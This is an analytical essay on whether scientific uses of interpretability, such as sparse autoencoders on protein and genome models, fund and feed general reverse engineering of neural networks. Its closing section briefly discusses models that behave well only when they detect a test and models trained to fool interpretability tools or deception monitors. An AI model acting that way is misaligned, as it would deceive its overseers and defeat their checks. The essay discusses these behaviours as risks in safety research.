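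New molecules and materials are easier to protect, since a company can patent the compound itself. It could also keep a useful model feature secret while it tests hypotheses based on it. Secrecy would protect the company, but other researchers couldn't check the result or reuse the method.

Public funders and charities want other people to use what they pay for, so they are better suited than companies to fund discoveries that anyone could copy.

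### Whether the money reaches general methods

A science customer usually wants an answer about one model, which can require little ambitious interpretability. EVEE needed only probes, without reverse-engineering the rest of Evo 2. A customer happy with EVEE might pay for more probes without ever paying for a better theory of how networks compute.

Investors' money is more flexible, because Goodfire can spend the $150 million on foundational research without asking a hospital to approve each project. The company says it will continue to invest in such research, and points out that interpretability wouldn't exist without basic research. But it doesn't publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to general methods, or how much investors contributed because they expected revenue from science.

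Interpretability also has a scientific use that doesn't depend on discovering anything. On its life-sciences page, Goodfire offers to check whether a model's predictions rely on real biology or on artefacts in the data. A company developing a blood test would want to know if its classifier was detecting how long the samples had been frozen. Finding that out before an expensive trial could save a lot of money.

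Checking models may be a steadier business than looking for discoveries, because customers benefit even from a disappointing answer. It is also closer to what safety researchers want, since they too need to know whether a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. But simple checks will often be enough here too. A company worried that its classifier is responding to how long samples were frozen can compare samples stored for different periods, without looking inside the classifier.

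### Public and philanthropic money

James Zou's laboratory at Stanford, which studied the features in ESM-2, provides the clearest sign that science funders pay for general methods. In a 2026 paper on SAE methods, the laboratory acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH funds health research, the NSF funds most other fields of science, and neither depends on concern about AI safety for its budget.

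An acknowledgement doesn't show how much of a grant went to interpretability, though, or whether the application mentioned it. A professor with a grant for studying proteins might let a student spend six months on SAEs. This is still science funding spent on methods, but the amount depends on what a few laboratories find interesting and could fall quickly if they moved on.

Some of this work is cheap. Kendiukhov, working alone and reporting no external funding, catalogued more than 100,000 features for his SAE atlas of Geneformer and scGPT. Jedryszek and Crook's low screening costs suggest the same. Applying existing tools to an open model may need little funding of any kind, though developing better tools or training SAEs on very large models costs far more.

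The most thorough negative result came from someone with no funder. A company that sells interpretability to biologists has little reason to publish evidence that the models contain almost nothing about gene regulation. If the work depended on science customers instead of grants and unpaid effort, fewer negative results might be published.

The Arc Institute supports interpretability work on its model Evo 2, and Biohub, which is backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, supports it on its model ESMC. Both are nonprofit biology institutes with an obvious scientific reason to understand their models. But for them interpretability is a small addition to an expensive model, and neither seems to have said how much it spends on this work.

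Companies have also paid for this work from their research budgets. Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues began the work on AlphaZero. DeepMind could afford the chess research without earning revenue from it. Because an AI laboratory paid for this scientific use of interpretability, it is weak evidence of whether scientists would pay for such work on their own.

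### Comparison with spending on AI safety

No public figure gives the total that safety-motivated funders and AI laboratories spent on interpretability in 2025 or 2026. Most available figures cover broader categories. For example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through a 2025 call for technical AI safety research. The call included interpretability but didn't set aside a fixed share for it.

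AI laboratories have much larger budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if 0.1% of this computing budget went to interpretability, it would come to about $12 million a year, excluding salaries, and 1% would come to about $119 million, which isn't far below Goodfire's Series B.

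The true share could be outside that range, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Anthropic outspends science funders. They show, however, that a laboratory could match all the known public grants with a very small part of its budget. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measures of how it allocates computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Separate figures for interpretability from several laboratories would make a proper comparison possible.

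The figures for science are no better. Goodfire's $150 million round covers language models as well as biology, and the acknowledgements give no amounts. Counting the whole round as science money would be misleading, as would counting it as safety money on the basis of Goodfire's stated mission of alignment.

### If safety funding stopped

Without the safety motive, scientific institutions and companies would probably still pay for some interpretability. Arc, Biohub and university laboratories would want to know what their models had learned, and companies would want to check that their medical classifiers were reliable. There should also be more scientific models to examine each year. Many of these funders are used to failed hypotheses, and a drug company that abandons most of its candidates won't give up on a method because one blood marker didn't work.

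This is the best case for science as a lasting second source of funding. Safety funding can be unreliable too, because it depends on a few rich donors and laboratories and on political pressure that may not last. Even a fairly small second source could keep some researchers employed through a year when safety funding falls.

Science funding protects this work less if it tends to end when safety funding does. Suppose safety funding has a 20% chance of ending over the next decade and science funding has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 10%, half the risk of relying on safety funding alone. But if science funding always ends when safety funding does, the chance of losing both is still 20%, so science funding gives no protection.

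The same investors fund Goodfire's biology and safety work, so a collapse in AI investment would hurt both. Some of these investors may also value the biology mainly as proof that Goodfire can understand networks in general, and would lose interest in it if they stopped caring about safe and controllable AI. Public science grants would better protect the biology work from these risks, though they are probably much smaller.

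A failed claim could also hurt Goodfire more than it would hurt a drug company, because Goodfire's public case for scientific discovery relies heavily on the Alzheimer's marker. If the larger study finds no effect, potential customers may conclude that the method doesn't work, even though one failure would be poor evidence of that. Describing the marker as a major finding before it has been confirmed makes that reaction more likely.

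So far, science looks like a real but small source of money for interpretability, mostly to apply existing methods. Commercial demand from AI developers seems far larger, but it is closely tied to safety problems and the pressure that follows them. The estimate of funding from science should rise considerably if a customer with no interest in AI safety pays Goodfire or a competitor for a second project after the first project's hypothesis has failed.

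## Whether people and methods flow back into general reverse engineering

Science could also help ambitious interpretability without funding it directly. A biologist who learns to train SAEs on protein models might later study language models, and a technique invented for genome models might work on any network. Both have happened a few times, though it is often hard to tell whether science or concern about safety was the reason.

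### Researchers who moved between subjects

Tom McGrath was the lead author of the first AlphaZero study and a co-author of the one with the grandmasters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists him at Goodfire by January 2025. In November 2026 he and four colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which is about a language model. He clearly moved from chess to general reverse engineering, but he was already an AI researcher at DeepMind when he studied chess, so the chess work didn't bring him into AI from another field.

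Elana Simon and Etowah Adams are better examples. Each was the first author of a study of features in ESM-2, and Adams is also one of the Evo 2 preprint's many co-authors. They later wrote a paper with James Zou about SAEs in general, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026). An NSF graduate fellowship supports Simon and an NIH training grant supports Adams, so science funders helped two people become experts on SAEs, probably without deciding that SAEs were worth funding. AI safety may also have attracted them to the work, since the paper's impact statement lists it before biology among the possible benefits.

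Short events also introduce people to the field. Guntoro and colleagues' preprint on antibiotic-resistance genes came out of a hackathon, and Apart Research, which runs hackathons on AI safety, has a project on METAGENE-1, a model trained on genetic material from wastewater. Projects like these attract biologists partly through biosecurity, which is a safety concern, so they are weak evidence that scientific interest alone brings people in. Scientific conferences may bring in more people. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted both Adams's protein study and the paper on SAEs in general, and a biologist who presents there will meet people who study language models.

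Some researchers have moved away from general reverse engineering. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the grandmaster study, turned her interpretability work towards teaching people what networks know. She draws on the zone of proximal development, an idea from education that covers tasks a learner can manage with help but not alone. This work is useful, but it takes an experienced researcher's time away from working out how networks compute.

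We can't infer the size of the flow, or even its direction, from a handful of careers. Suppose 30 biologists try interpretability and 10 are still doing it three years later, but 6 of those 10 would have joined anyway because they worried about AI. Scientific applications have then added 4 people to the field. If 5 experienced researchers leave language models for biology in the same period, general reverse engineering has lost one person overall. Author lists would show the 10 who stayed, but not the 20 who left or why anyone joined.

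### Why AlphaFold3 kills SAE features

The best example of a method returning to general reverse engineering is Simon and colleagues' explanation of dead features, which no input activates. They trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of network. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, an old language model, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

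They had expected to find that something went wrong during training, but most of the features were dead before training began. In the worst layers, a few of the numbers in the activation are large and nearly the same for every input. An SAE scores feature $i$ by multiplying the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by the feature's weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, and this score has two parts:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

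Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one number in the activation is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that number adds 10 to every score, so the feature is always active, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the feature is never active. The weights start out random, so chance determines whether most features are always active or never active.

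Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each number. For a TopK SAE that keeps $k$ of its $n$ features, they derive the share that should be dead at the start when $\gamma$ is large:

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ is the value above which a share $k/n$ of that distribution lies, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, so the formula gives $\Phi(2.42 - 0.28)$, or 98%, matching the 98% the researchers report before training. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and DNA models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features was 0.89.

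Training should eventually fix this, because an SAE also learns a constant offset that can cancel $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, but it learns the offset slowly. On artificial data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used to revive dead features helps when $\gamma$ is moderate, but not when it is this high.

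The remedy is to start the offset at the average activation. This reduced dead features at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. The SAEs also became more useful. On ESM3, one with 2,048 features matched 100 of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 73 for an SAE four times as large without the change. The older DNA model Evo 1 was an exception, because 4 of its 4,096 independent directions account for 99% of the variation in its activations. Few features can compete then, so the researchers had to rescale the directions so that all varied equally.

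The change made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models, and the researchers could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. Most of the immediate benefit therefore goes to biology and vision. The general field gains an explanation for a step that people had been using inconsistently. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average and said only that it helped, while researchers at Anthropic did something equivalent in 2023 and left it out of later work. Anyone can now calculate $\gamma$ for a new network before training an SAE on it.

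This is a contribution to general methods, and work on language models alone might not have led to it, because the ones in the study barely have the problem. But the vision model DINOv3 was among the worst affected, so someone working on images could have found the same cause without studying biological models.

### Concept-first search and curved representations

It is less clear whether two other ideas from genome models have influenced the study of language models. One is contrastive feature search, which Brixi and colleagues used to find Evo 2 features by starting from a known concept. Mukherjee argues in a blog post that the method deserves attention outside biology, and says he knew of no other work on SAEs that had used it. He suggests using it to find language-model features for buggy code or racial slurs, which would be much quicker than labelling every feature and then searching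 the labels. He also recommends it for weather models, because their raw data are as hard for people to read as DNA.

Language model researchers use very similar methods, but they probably didn't get them from genomics. Comparing average activations on two sets of text is a standard way to find a steering direction, and one SAEBench test selects features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples.

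The other idea is that a network may store some knowledge as a curved surface, as Evo 2 does with the bacterial family tree. A year before Goodfire's study of Evo 2, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) showed that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Goodfire has since looked for such shapes in several kinds of model. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a method that finds groups of a few dimensions instead of single directions. In a vision model, one group represents rabbits, with the ears in one place and the face in another, and another group follows a wolf's movements as it walks. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools, each suited to a different part of a network. In the genome study, the tree was hard to extract with SAEs,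 which may have helped Goodfire see their limits, but nothing published shows that the newer method came from that work.

Ideas could plausibly spread through overlapping staff even when no paper records it. The same company has found curves in DNA models, in Pleiades and in vision models, and its researchers presumably discuss their work with each other.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

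Goodfire is also a test of whether a company with scientific partners funds basic reverse engineering. In October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the result of many months of work on image and language models with no obvious application to biology. He argues against superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Superposition is the main reason to train SAEs, so if he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first translating them into features.

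Cammarata uses "neurons" to mean the hidden units of a network's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The most famous confusing neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that it detects V shapes. He thinks a neuron usually starts by responding to one pattern and adds related ones during training. One language neuron, for instance, first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

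In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to an article in Hindustan Times. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's strong positive values and strong negative values count separately.)

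With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The definition of "one main job" matters far more. Cammarata says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on how broadly one defines a job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, admires the work but points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% is between figures that aren't directly comparable.

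A loose definition would make almost any neuron look orderly. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains the theory using an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, kiwifruit, insulin and several other things, all made or grown in Italy. The example illustrates well how a neuron could be more orderly than it looks, but it also shows how easily a clever person or a language model could find something in common among unrelated things.

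#### Tests of the essay

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something new, and the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tests descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model divides much of its work among groups of neurons called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Given a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely on the same subject. In a harder test, the other model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these estimates undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

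They also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If most activations hardly matter, there is much less to explain. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. An explanation of a single prediction would therefore get longer as models grew.

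Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the essay. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to unrelated prompts, such as those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They did this work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, so in this case an AI developer, not a science funder, brought people into general reverse engineering.

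The strongest doubts are about whether explanations of neurons are complete. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it, according to Hindustan Times. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when another neuron is also active. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda also thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

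Others doubt that the approach will scale. According to the Hindustan Times article, it is too early to tell whether it will work on the millions of neurons in the largest models. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, and expects AI agents to run most of the experiments. However, the companion paper's detailed tests cover only one much smaller model. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

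#### What the essay shows about funding

Whether or not the theory holds up, Goodfire funded and published a long piece of basic research, so a company that works with biologists can also support general reverse engineering. But its biology work may not have paid for the research. Demand from AI developers would explain the essay just as well, since Goodfire's investors mostly talk about controlling language models, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was considering buying the company.

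That demand may also affect what becomes public. ITPro reports that Goodfire's new work inside OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it discovers. Useful methods could stay private for a while if they depend on details of OpenAI's models.

Biologists might benefit from Cammarata's essay more than they contributed to it. In Simon and Zou's study of ESM-2, SAE features matched far more annotations than neurons did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, because the study used "neurons" to mean the 320 numbers that each layer passes to the next, while he studies the hidden units inside the MLP blocks, of which the smallest ESM-2 has 1,280 per layer. Matching those units against Swiss-Prot would be an easy way to test whether protein models are "clean" too.

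### Finding one feature and ruling out a threat

Even a method that works on both kinds of model may be less useful for safety than for science. A biologist needs only one informative feature, but someone who wants to show that a model will never deceive its users has to be confident about everything that could contribute to deception.

A tool for interpreting networks could be excellent for scientific discovery but inadequate for guaranteeing safety. Suppose researchers use it to correctly understand 90% of a network's neurons, and each neuron is equally likely to be among those they understand. If a dangerous behaviour depends on ten neurons, the chance that they understand all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A biologist who needs to understand only one of ten informative neurons would almost certainly succeed.

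Interpretations of scientific models are also easier to check. Swiss-Prot records where many proteins bind zinc, and a biologist can run an experiment when the database has no answer. There is no comparable record of which sentences a language model wrote with an intention to deceive. However, it is easier to guess what a feature in a language model means, because anyone can read the model's inputs and outputs.

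A protein model also has no goals to conceal. Safety researchers worry about models that behave well only when they detect a test, and a developer who trains a model to look harmless to an interpretability tool might teach it to fool the tool. Success with ESM-2 is no evidence of how well a method would work on a model that deceives in these ways.

These differences matter most to researchers who want a complete account. Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal, which depends on methods that leave little unexplained. Cammarata also favours aiming for the whole network. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece limits where the others can go, and suggests that understanding everything may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. The two seem to disagree about how much progress Cammarata's essay represents,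 since a post that thezvi quotes lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought it was merely fine.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the opposite approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend starting from a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a task with a checkable result, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. On this view, a monitor that catches half of a model's attempts to deceive would be worthwhile even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

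Scientific discovery fits the pragmatic programme better than it fits general reverse engineering, because partial understanding is useful, results can be checked, and a probe is often enough. If science brings more people into interpretability, most of them will probably learn to work this way. Some of their habits, such as comparing an SAE with a simple baseline, would also improve safety research.

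Small scientific models could still be good practice for the ambitious programme of reverse engineering. The smallest ESM-2 is tiny by current standards, and researchers could check many parts of an explanation against protein databases. But researchers who only want to find a new binding site don't need a complete account of ESM-2, so safety funders would probably have to pay for one.
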